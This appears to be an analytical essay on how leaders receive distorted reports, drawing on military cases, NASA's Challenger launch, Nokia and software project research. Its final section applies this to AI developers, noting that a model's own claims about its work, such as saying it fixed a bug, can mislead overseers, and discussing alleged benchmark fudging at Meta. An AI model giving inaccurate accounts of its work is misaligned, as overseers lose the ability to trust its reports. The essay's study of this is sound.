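In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the commander and political commissar of China's Rocket Force together. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers, one of whom had once commanded the Rocket Force, and accused both of taking bribes. In October 2025 it announced that it had expelled another nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, and the Rocket Force commander appointed in 2023. In January 2026 the defence ministry said it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman,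 and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff. That left Xi with only one active colleague on a commission that had started with seven members.

The faults in the missiles are only alleged. In January 2024 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with American intelligence, reported that some missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids would not open properly. Later that year the Pentagon's annual report on China's forces mentioned fraud in silo construction and said China had probably repaired the silos. Neither account says what officers had told Xi. If the lids were faulty, someone presumably certified them anyway, perhaps without ever seeing them tested.

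In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, China's first such test over open ocean in more than forty years. The test showed that one missile worked, but it was much weaker evidence that the others would, because the force could choose which missile to fire.

Xi may have ordered the purges because he learned that officers had deceived him, in which case his information has improved. He may also have wanted to remove officers with too much power. When the army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu, it stressed that they had undermined Xi's authority over the armed forces. Both men had fought in the border wars with Vietnam, which few serving officers have done, so Xi lost advisers who had first-hand experience of battle. Whatever his motive, their successors have good reason to be careful about what they report.

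Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, who commanded the US Office of Naval Intelligence, said in April 2023 that there were "strong indications" that Xi did not know everything his security forces were doing. According to CEPA, he also said that bad news in dictatorships sometimes gets adulterated on its way up. Studeman gave no evidence in public, and he was talking mainly about what the forces did rather than how strong they were. The CEPA writer speculates that Xi may not have known when a Chinese coast guard ship pointed a laser at a Philippine crew. Two months after Studeman's remarks, Biden said that Xi had not known about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States that February. If Biden was right, Xi's officers had kept quiet about a mission rather than a weakness in their forces.

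Careers in China's foreign ministry give more systematic, though indirect, evidence of who gets to advise the leadership. *The Politics of Promotion in China's Foreign Policy Bureaucracy* (Jost, 2025) examines more than 11,000 appointments of 1,357 senior officials between 1949 and 2023. Diplomats who had spent more of their careers abroad were less likely to reach the top, and there was only mixed evidence that good performance helped. The people with the most direct knowledge of other countries may therefore be the least likely to advise on them. A ministry in a democracy could also have this problem, which is different from officials lying to their leaders.

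### Body counts and the missing guerrillas in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, could replace them. Units therefore reported how many they had killed, and commanders judged one another partly by the totals. For *The War Managers* (1977), the historian and retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Sixty-one per cent of those who replied said that units had often inflated their body counts.

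A body count could be wrong even when nobody made up a number. In Operation Speedy Express, a six-month campaign in the Mekong Delta that began in December 1968, the Ninth Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. Captured weapons were a useful check because an officer who had claimed too many dead soldiers could not easily produce their rifles. Some of the dead may have been unarmed porters, and survivors may have carried away some of the guns, but an internal army inquiry later estimated that the division had killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians.

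By 1967 the army and the CIA were also quarrelling over how many enemies were left. Westmoreland's headquarters put the total just below 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst working from captured documents, thought it was closer to 600,000. They differed mostly over part-time fighters, especially village militias, who planted mines and booby traps but seldom fought in formed units. Leaving them out was not absurd, but the reasons had a lot to do with publicity. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that a figure above 400,000 would spoil the "image of success" the command had been presenting. George Carver, who led the CIA's side in talks in Saigon, cabled that Westmoreland seemed to have effectively ordered that the total stay below 300,000.

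Carver then agreed to a compromise. The final estimate, in November 1967, was between 223,000 and 248,000 enemy soldiers and guerrillas. It listed political organisers separately and gave no figure for the militias. A reader comparing it with earlier totals might have concluded that the enemy was shrinking. Two months later, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

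It isn't clear that this deceived President Lyndon Johnson. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, later said that Johnson had known about the dispute. Westmoreland sued CBS for libel over a 1982 documentary that accused him of a conspiracy, but he dropped the case in 1985 without any payment, after his own former intelligence chief had testified for CBS. The cables show that officers chose figures with the press in mind, which is much better evidence of an attempt to mislead the public than of an attempt to mislead the president.

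The American army was miscounting the enemy, but it used those figures to measure its own performance. If the enemy had 600,000 people instead of 300,000, the same number of deaths would wear the enemy down half as fast, and the army would be further from being able to win than it appeared from its reports.

### The Afghan army on paper

In July 2021 President Biden said that the Afghan government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban. Kabul fell on 15 August. The official record supported the 300,000 figure. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the office that Congress created to audit American spending there, had just published a reported strength of 300,699, including nearly 119,000 police.

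SIGAR had been warning about such numbers for years. Commanders listed "ghost soldiers", who had died, deserted or never existed, and kept their pay. In 2019 American officials began taking the figures from a new payroll system that used biometric records such as fingerprints. Reported strength fell to about 254,000, nearly a fifth lower than a year earlier. Some of the drop came from a change in how troops were counted, and the new system could not show whether a soldier was at his post on a given day. After the collapse, the former finance minister Khalid Payenda said that most of the 300,000 had been ghosts, but he had served in the defeated government, so his account may be self-serving.

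Ratings of quality were no more reliable. In 2010 SIGAR found that the Americans had given their top rating to a police force in Baghlan-e-Jadid district that later fell apart. The district became too dangerous for the auditors to visit. In 2011 the coalition renamed the top grade from "independent" to "independent with advisors". The number of units with that grade then rose, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, attributed part of the rise to the new definition. The officers who rated Afghan units were often responsible for training them, so they were grading their own work. Bob Crowley, an American colonel who advised on the war in 2013 and 2014, told SIGAR that staff had altered "every data point" to present the best possible picture. The Washington Post published his interview in 2019 after suing for it.

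Still, Biden had plenty of unflattering information. SIGAR's reports were public, and in June 2021 American intelligence reportedly thought that Kabul might fall within six months of the withdrawal. In a phone call on 23 July, which Reuters later published, Biden told Afghanistan's president that there was a need to "project a different picture", whether or not it was true that things were going badly. He had also decided to leave even if the Afghan army could not cope. Nobody in his government seems to have expected the army to disappear in eleven days, but they might not have predicted that even with an accurate count of its soldiers. In 2022 SIGAR said that the most important cause of the collapse was the American decision to withdraw, because Afghan troops had relied on American air support and contractors and lost heart when these left.

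### Do personalist dictators start more conflicts?

Anecdotes like these can show that filtering happens in both kinds of regime, but not where it is worse. Jessica Weeks tried to compare regimes more systematically in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She thought researchers had lumped together dictatorships that work very differently. Some have a ruling party or junta that can remove the leader, while in a personalist regime the leader controls appointments and policy and nobody can effectively check him. To measure this, she used the political scientist Barbara Geddes's answers to yes-or-no questions about each regime, such as whether the leader personally controlled access to high office. She also recorded whether the leader and his inner circle were soldiers or civilians.

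Weeks then looked at which governments started militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999 (threats, displays or uses of force against another state). Civilian dictatorships whose leaders had to answer to colleagues, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin and communist North Vietnam, were no more likely to start disputes than democracies were. Personalist dictators and military juntas started more.

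Poor information is only one of Weeks's explanations. A leader whose subordinates depend on him for their jobs will hear fewer objections. But he may also be more ambitious, since few cautious people seize absolute power, and Weeks finds that personalist leaders are less likely to lose office after a defeat. Either could make him start more disputes, even with perfect reports. The juntas also started more disputes, even though their members know a lot about armies and can remove a leader who blunders. This may be because soldiers tend to see force as a normal tool.

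Leaders who misjudge their strength should lose more of the wars they start. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted wars from 1816 to 1987, excluding draws. Democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started, dictatorships 21 of 35, and regimes in between 15 of 26. Reiter and Stam argue that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish defeat, and that open debate gives these leaders better information.

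With only fifteen democratic wars, a few different decisions about what counts as starting or winning one would change the result. Alexander Downes (2009) made several such changes in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, including adding draws, and found no reliable advantage for democracies. He also pointed to Johnson, who escalated in Vietnam despite serious doubts about winning, partly because he feared that backing down would hurt him politically. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is hard to classify for another reason, which is that a list of victories and defeats would reflect only how well the planners predicted the fighting. Egorov and Sonin note that the fighting went much as the planners expected, but that they dramatically underestimated the cost of what came afterwards.

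### The same country, well and badly informed

Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser as Egypt's president, was also an autocrat, but he judged his army much better than Nasser had before the defeat by Israel in 1967. According to Brooks, he and his officers worked out a limited plan for the October 1973 war, based on a sober analysis of what Egypt could achieve. He overruled his military chiefs several times, and eventually recovered the Sinai through a peace treaty. Egypt was an autocracy in both wars, so something else must explain the difference.

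Brooks thinks that how well informed a political leader is depends on the leader's relationship with the army's commanders, specifically how much power each side has and how deeply they disagree about policy and the army's interests.

| Who has more power | Little disagreement | Deep disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The political leader | best assessment, with open debate | clear decisions and good oversight, but less debate |
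| Neither | poor, because nobody knows who decides | worst, because each side guards its information |
| The military | clear decisions, but weak on politics and diplomacy | much the same |

Brooks places Nasser at the bottom of the scale because he and his military chief were rivals. Officers in such a rivalry also grow wary of joint meetings with politicians. Sadat had the upper hand over his officers, so they gained less by hiding information from him. Brooks also applies the theory to democracies, and blames strained relations between civilian and military leaders for much of the poor American planning for post-war Iraq.

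Brooks compares eight cases, enough to show how the mechanism might work but too few to estimate how much it matters. Knowing whether a leader won or lost also makes it hard to judge impartially whether his quarrels with his generals were healthy debate or dysfunction.

### Can officials check one another?

Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* offers the broadest comparison. By his count, states have failed to achieve their goals in over half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. He asks whether a leader's links to diplomats, soldiers and spies affect the risk of failure. He distinguishes three main types of link by whether officials can reach the leader and whether they can see one another's reports.

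- In an **integrated** system, they can do both. A diplomat in the room can question a general's forecast.
- In a **siloed** system, each agency reports to the leader separately. He hears plenty, but nobody outside the army can check what the army tells him.
- In a **fragmented** system, the leader keeps officials out of his decisions. They stop looking for information that nobody will use, and what they already know may never reach him.

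Jost classified these arrangements in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed. Mastro thinks the most important result is that these arrangements predict decisions in crises better than regime type does. Nearly two in five leaders switched from one type of system to another, and most did so after years in office. A country's constitution or a leader's personality would not easily explain these changes.

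His case studies show the same government doing well under one system and badly under another.

| Crisis | Regime | Links to officials | Jost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 1962 | dictatorship under Mao | integrated | avoided miscalculation |
| China and the Soviet Union, 1969 | dictatorship under Mao | fragmented | miscalculated |
| India and China, 1962 | democracy | fragmented | miscalculated |
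| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | democracy | integrated | performed better |
| Pakistan and India, 1999 | elected government, powerful army | siloed | miscalculated |
| United States in Vietnam, 1965 | democracy | unusually fragmented | miscalculated |

In each failure, Jost finds officials who knew something important. Advisers to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, feared that India could not hold the outposts it was setting up on land China also claimed. Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries would not tolerate Pakistan seizing heights at Kargil in Kashmir, but Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had no system for checking the army's advice against theirs. American war games had repeatedly predicted that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up the insurgency in the South.

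Elected leaders, like dictators, can have reason to shut out officials who might threaten them politically. An official who understands policy well can leak, resign loudly or turn the legislature against the leader, even if he would never join a coup. According to Jost, Johnson feared that officials would endanger his domestic programme. Mastro describes how Johnson replaced much of the formal National Security Council process with informal Tuesday lunches.

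However, a leader can fail in a crisis without having miscalculated. A leader who knows he has only a 30 per cent chance of success may still start a crisis because success would be worth a great deal to him. Such leaders will fail 70 per cent of the time, even with perfect information. Johnson may have been partly in this position. In a recorded phone call in May 1964, he told an adviser that Vietnam wasn't worth fighting for but that he didn't see how to get out. He had heard bad news about the war, so the missing war games might not have changed much.

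A correlation also doesn't show that the meetings themselves improved the decisions. Leaders choose their own systems, and a leader who feels safe enough to let officials argue in front of him may also be less inclined to gamble abroad. Mastro mentions that American allies were more likely to have integrated systems. A country with a powerful ally may succeed in a crisis because its opponent fears the ally, regardless of who attended its cabinet meetings. The paired cases help here, since Mao led China in both 1962 and 1969. But by 1969 he was older, had recently turned the Cultural Revolution on his own officials, and faced a different enemy.

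### Why counting failures is misleading

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from disasters, which makes bad reports seem to lead to defeat more often than they do. Suppose 100 leaders receive filtered reports and 100 receive accurate ones. Of the misinformed leaders, 25 start a war and 20 lose it. Of the well-informed leaders, 10 start a war and 4 lose it. A historian who studies the 24 defeats will find filtered reports behind 20 of them, or 83 per cent, but only 20 per cent of misinformed leaders lost a war. The other 80 either won or never went to war, so there is little reason to examine their files.

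Accurate reports leave even less trace. When a general says that an attack will fail and the leader drops the idea, there may be no crisis for Jost to count and no inquiry to publish the memo. Secrecy also makes it harder to compare regimes. Congress paid SIGAR to find inflated figures in Afghanistan, and a libel case revealed the dispute over Viet Cong numbers, but most of what Saddam heard would still be secret if he had stayed in power. Democracies may therefore seem worse informed than they are, because outsiders can see their mistakes. The same could be true of dictators, since those whose archives open up tend to be the ones who made ruinous mistakes.

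There are still good reasons to expect personalist dictators to hear less of the truth. Sam Adams accused his superiors of falsifying intelligence and worked at the CIA for several more years, while Saddam had a minister killed for suggesting that he step down. An elected leader who ignores official reports can also learn of a problem from newspapers or opponents in the legislature. But the research suggests that whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship explains only part of the difference. It matters at least as much whether one person can punish everybody who might contradict him, and whether officials from different agencies can check one another's claims in front of him. A constitution makes some of these arrangements more likely but doesn't guarantee them, as Johnson's presidency and Mao's earlier years show.

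Nobody has directly measured whether dictators are worse informed than elected leaders. That would require a sample of internal reports from both kinds of regime, chosen without regard to how things turned out, and an independent record of the facts to compare them with. Martinez's study of night lights comes closest, but it examined the figures that governments publish rather than the ones their leaders see.

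## How do companies and agencies misjudge their own products?

NASA was badly wrong about the space shuttle, Nokia was wrong about its smartphone software, and ordinary software managers often send up reports that they know to be too rosy. A company can cut the budget of a manager who brings bad news, pass him over for promotion or dismiss him, but it cannot kill or imprison him, and he can usually find another job. The misjudgements at companies and civilian agencies therefore suggest that subordinates do not filter their reports mainly out of fear for their lives.

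### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, had built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. The cold that morning made the rubber too stiff to seal one of the joints, and hot gas burned through it.

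Thiokol's engineers had discussed problems with the joints for years, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. After several flights, they found that hot gas had eaten into a ring or blown past it. In July 1985, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that a failure could kill the crew. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

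Thiokol and NASA argued about this in a conference call. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that four engineers later testified that NASA's experts had attacked their data. NASA officials replied that the data "didn't hold together", and their objection had some merit, because gas had blown past the rings on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers came back and recommended launching, although the engineers had not changed their minds.

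This is close to what happens in Prendergast's model. Thiokol, which had nothing worse to fear than an unhappy customer, reported its own finding, learned that the customer disagreed, and then reported what the customer thought.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought they would almost certainly not have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, the head of Marshall, knew about Thiokol's concerns. He testified that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the most senior launch officials, the Los Angeles Times reported.

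The Rogers Commission may have been too confident that better reports would have stopped the Challenger launch. Officials at NASA headquarters had heard a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985 and let the shuttle keep flying. The engineers also lacked the evidence that would have helped them most, a comparison of all the earlier flights by temperature, which investigators made after the accident. All four flights with the coldest joints had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. During the call before the launch, people mostly discussed the flights with damage, but the pattern is visible only when the flights without damage are included.

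### Did anybody hide anything?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to accept damaged O-rings together, under the agency's own rules. She calls this the "normalisation of deviance", and rejects the idea that managers knowingly took a deadly risk and concealed it. As McEntire summarises it, each successful launch with an eroded ring made the next one easier to accept. On the night before the launch, Thiokol formally withdrew its objection, so a manager who followed the rules had none to pass on.

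If Vaughan is right, the official papers should describe the damage openly and explain why NASA could accept it, whereas if managers concealed the danger, the papers should play the damage down. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman writes that the papers gave the arguments for accepting each risk and that the standards had become steadily less strict.

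On one flight, for example, hot gas eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut through a full radius, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Likewise, the rings were not designed to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

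NASA had also relaxed its rules for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. At first, an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. NASA then applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. When blades began to crack, it limited them to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which it had found the earliest crack. But that crack could have formed at any time since the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds, and some later tests found cracks at 1,150. Finally, NASA stopped counting a blade as failed unless it broke, so an official could truthfully report that no engine had ever failed.

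The records therefore favour Vaughan's account of the years before the accident. Feynman thought the standards slipped because engineers could not meet them in time for the planned launches. So NASA was under pressure to produce good news, but it could do this without anyone lying, by changing what counted as good news.

Her account fits the night before the launch less well. By then Thiokol's engineers clearly did not share the managers' standards, and the officials who made the decision never heard that. Lucas may have followed the rules, but a rule that lets managers keep settled disputes to themselves also filters reports. McEntire says NASA's engineers knew about the rings and signed off on the launch anyway. That is misleading, because the engineers who knew most about the rings kept objecting after their managers had given in.

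### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The estimates Feynman heard for the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. If management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

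The engineers did not all agree with one another either. He collected these estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people who built the engines were much more optimistic than the outsider. This is consistent with people judging their own work kindly, although four estimates are too few to show that they do.

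By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that was 79 per cent if the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed. Somebody who started out undecided between the two figures should therefore have ended up only 56 per cent confident in management's. The damaged O-rings were better evidence of the risk than the safe landings, but officials counted flights with damage as further successes.

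NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles by the time it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing at least two would be 39 per cent if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it were management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The risk was not constant, because NASA changed the design after Challenger, but no plausible adjustment for this would make management's figure credible.

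Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated to keep government funding or sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The claim that success was "necessarily" almost certain comes from a document about the safety of launching plutonium power supplies. NASA had reason to make that document reassuring, so the claim is weak evidence of what managers privately thought. But NASA put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on Challenger in front of a national audience. An agency that privately expected to lose one flight in a hundred would probably have been more careful, so most of the error was probably sincere.

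The same agency judged its flight software much more accurately. An independent group tested each new program as a suspicious customer would, and everybody treated any error it found as serious. The group had found only about six. Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards there, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the testing because it seldom found anything.

### Nokia's smartphone software

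At the end of 2007 the Finnish company Nokia made about half of all smartphones sold worldwide. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and Microsoft later bought its phone business. Nokia's leaders had seen the danger coming. According to Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, they knew about Apple's iPhone roughly a year before its launch and repeatedly pressed their staff for touch screens. But they overestimated how quickly Nokia could write software to match Apple's.

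Between 2012 and 2014, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They concluded that top managers feared competitors and investors, while middle managers feared their bosses and one another. People told stories about a chairman who shouted and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Top managers demanded new phones quickly, and middle managers promised them even when they privately doubted they could deliver.

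Middle managers at Nokia described several ways people hid bad news. One said that his supervisor had told people to move the points on a chart to the right before showing it to executives. A unit that expected to be late said nothing, hoping that another unit would have to admit a delay first. Others staged demonstrations of progress or hid poor results from user tests. A top manager recalled that people always said phones were one or two months away, but the phones came out a year or two late. Managers who believe a phone is due in two months have little reason to start a six-month repair. Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, came out about a year and a half late, long enough for three such repairs.

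Some of these managers knew that silence would hurt them later, and one compared it to putting off a visit to the dentist. Their silence sounds more like the reluctance psychologists found in experiments on bad news than a calculated attempt to win promotion.

McEntire says that Nokia's middle managers knew for years that Symbian, the company's main smartphone software, was failing, but in the interviews many of them sincerely thought the iPhone was a bad phone, partly because the first model could not use the faster 3G networks. Their leaders encouraged this view. One top manager said he could not publicly call Symbian inferior because he feared for its sales and thought his staff had to believe in it. So top managers softened the news about competitors that they gave to middle managers, who softened the news about software that they reported back.

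### Was fear really the problem at Nokia?

The people interviewed already knew that Nokia had lost. A top manager could excuse himself by saying that his staff had lied, and a middle manager by saying that his boss was terrifying. Vuori and Huy tried to reduce this bias by asking about specific events and by asking people at different levels about the same ones. They also found documents from the time, including a 2007 newspaper article about fear among Nokia's employees and a consultant's report from the same year that said the employees lacked courage. Many of the admissions were embarrassing to the people who made them. Middle managers said they had misled their bosses, and top managers said they did not understand software.

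Vuori and Huy also showed their explanation to 23 of their interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They then sent a summary to 331 former managers and received 37 replies, all but three of which confirmed the main findings. The survey is weaker support than it appears, because nearly nine out of ten managers did not reply and their views are unknown.

There are also good technical and commercial explanations for Nokia's decline. Symbian was old and hard to work with. Nokia ran 40 to 50 phone projects a year, and each required its own changes to the software, which made it slower and more complicated. The whole industry was moving from radio hardware, where Nokia excelled, to software, where Apple and Google had a long head start. Samsung seems to have been the only established phone maker to prosper, and it used Google's software. Nokia might well have lost even if its leaders had received honest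 reports, although they could have discovered sooner that they needed another company's software.

Vuori and Huy point out that managers at Apple, Nokia's most successful competitor, were also afraid of their boss, Steve Jobs. But Jobs spent part of every day for six months working on the iPhone's display, so they could not easily mislead him about it. Nokia's top managers had no real expertise in software. If this comparison is sound, a frightening boss is most dangerous when he can't judge the work for himself.

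Middle managers did sometimes raise concerns with executives, who responded by pressing them harder. One top manager said that even people who understood intellectually how long a big change would take could not accept it, a problem of wishful thinking rather than bad information. The study gives good evidence that reports were too optimistic, partly because of fear, but it cannot show how much these reports contributed to Nokia's decline.

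### How often are software reports biased?

Challenger and Nokia are well known because they went wrong, so research on ordinary software projects gives a better idea of how common misleading reports are. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, by Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and two colleagues, reviews more than a decade of their studies. In one, Snow, Keil and Wallace examined the records of 56 experienced project managers and found that they biased their reports 60 per cent of the time. Optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias, so more than 40 per cent of all reports were too optimistic. Managers may exaggerate problems to get more time or money, or to look good when they solve them.

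An unbiased report can still be wrong, because managers misjudge their own projects. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* separates this honest error from deliberate bias and finds that the two together can make a report very inaccurate. Suppose a project is in serious trouble and deserves a red rating. The manager misjudges it as yellow 30 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the time he reports one colour better than he believes. An honest manager with the same judgement would report red in 70 cases out of 100. This one reports red in 42, yellow in 46 and green in 12. Each green report requires both a mistake and a lie, so looking only for lies would not fully explain it.

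Several of the studies examined why people shade their reports. A survey of about 250 people who worked on state government projects suggested that risk-takers and people with strong career ambitions misreport more. In a survey of 561 project managers, optimistic reporting was more common when the executive in charge had more power over the manager's career. Another study found that people were less willing to report a problem if they had caused it themselves or thought they still had time to fix it. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 people who worked on government systems, found more bias in large, important and weakly controlled projects, so the reports leaders receive may be least reliable on the projects they care about most.

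People spoke up more readily when they trusted their supervisor, and in one study of willingness to expose a failing project, that trust mattered more than any other factor. They were also more candid when their superiors were candid with them. Being able to blame an outside supplier made Americans more willing to report bad news, but not South Koreans, in a study that compared the two. The findings are fairly consistent, but much of the evidence comes from questionnaires and imaginary projects, and employees may find it easier to expose an imaginary failure than a real one.

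### Do companies have better safeguards than dictators?

An employee who can leave has less to lose by being honest. One man told MIT Sloan Management Review's researchers that he had sent many warnings about a project until his employers took him to lunch and let him go. Saddam's critics faced far worse, but the firing still removed the person sending the warnings. Leaving is harder where there are few similar employers. A senior manager at Nokia, for example, might have had to leave Finland to find an equally good job. A software leader who had already earned millions there did confront the top managers, and they sidelined him.

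Auditors can report problems that employees conceal, but they do not always get good information. The same researchers studied state government managers who reported to an oversight board. In several cases, aggressive questioning made project staff more secretive, which made the auditors more suspicious. Simply auditing less would not solve the problem, because weak controls are also associated with more bias. Some auditors also said that executives ignored them or played down their findings.

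HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, failed at its launch in October 2013, although outside consultants who reviewed the project had warned of many of the problems in late March. Senior White House officials heard about the warning in April, but members of Congress said they were still hearing in September that the project was on track. President Obama later said he would not have launched the site if he had known it would not work. If so, the warning either did not reach him or reached him in a much weaker form.

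Customers eventually show a company what its product is worth, but this can take time. In 2007 Nokia launched the N95, its most profitable phone ever, just as its software was falling behind. Excellent sales convinced some middle managers that they had nothing to worry about, but those sales reflected old strengths rather than the software Nokia would need next. When its phones later failed, Nokia replaced its chief executive, and his successor gave up on the company's own software within months. Saddam, by contrast, misjudged two wars with the United States and lost power only when a foreign army removed him.

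Companies may also promote people who are too optimistic. Suppose that ten managers compete to develop a phone that will take twelve months. Their estimates are honest and right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three months. If an executive gives the job to whoever promises the phone soonest, the winning estimate will on average be between seven and eight months, because she has picked the manager with the most optimistic error. Managers who see how she chooses will have a reason to shorten their estimates on purpose.

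Something like this seems to have happened at Nokia. One software manager would not promise what the executives wanted, and he said they cut his responsibilities and trusted people who would promise it. Top managers agreed that they had favoured new people with a clear, confident plan. If a company keeps promoting such people, the executives who read its reports will tend to be optimists themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review calls overconfidence "an occupational hazard in the executive suite", but neither it nor the Nokia interviews measure how much promotion contributes to the problem.

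## How could the same problem distort an AI developer's view of its own systems?

The leaders of an AI developer learn what a new model can do from two sources. Their staff test it and report the results, much as colonels report on their brigades. The model also describes its own work, for instance when it tells an engineer that it has fixed a bug. Either source can mislead the leaders, whereas a general only has to worry about her officers' reports, because tanks don't describe their own condition. The errors add up if staff pass on a model's claims without checking them.

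### What a bad result costs the staff

Employees who test a model make choices that affect its score, such as which version to test and how many attempts to allow. They or their managers then condense many results into a short summary for the executives who decide on the launch. A disappointing summary may delay the launch or make a rival's model look better, so everyone involved has some reason to prefer the choices that give higher scores.

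A developer welcomes high scores on coding tests, but if tests show that the same model can break into computer networks, the developer may have to add safeguards or postpone the release. Staff who want to launch on time therefore have reason to overstate how useful the model is and understate how dangerous it is. If a chief executive assumed that her staff exaggerate everything the model can do and discounted all their figures, she would judge its usefulness more accurately but underestimate the danger even more.

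Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, and critics soon accused the company of gaming the benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

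Every score in such a list can be genuine even if no single model earned them all. Suppose a team has five versions of a model. Each averages 70 per cent across many benchmarks, and its scores vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the team publishes the best of the five scores on each benchmark, the published average will be nearly 75 per cent, which is higher than any single version's average.

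If LeCun is right, Meta misled the public, but it is harder to tell whether anyone misled Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. LeCun said Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. This suggests Zuckerberg had not known, but he might have been just as upset that people had found out, or that the model was a flop. LeCun is also a single witness, and he was leaving to start his own company. The scores Zuckerberg saw before the launch would settle the question.

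The punishment could make later reports more or less honest. Employees who saw it have more reason not to fudge a score, but also more reason to fear presenting a poor one. If Zuckerberg sidelined the whole organisation, he punished honest people too, so an employee who discovers fudging next time may hesitate to expose his own team.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Staff can also be wrong when they have nobody to please. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI tools helped 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task.

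Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured it in a small group of programmers who knew their software extremely well and used tools from early 2025. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. In a later experiment with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect.

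METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which would have shown a large effect.

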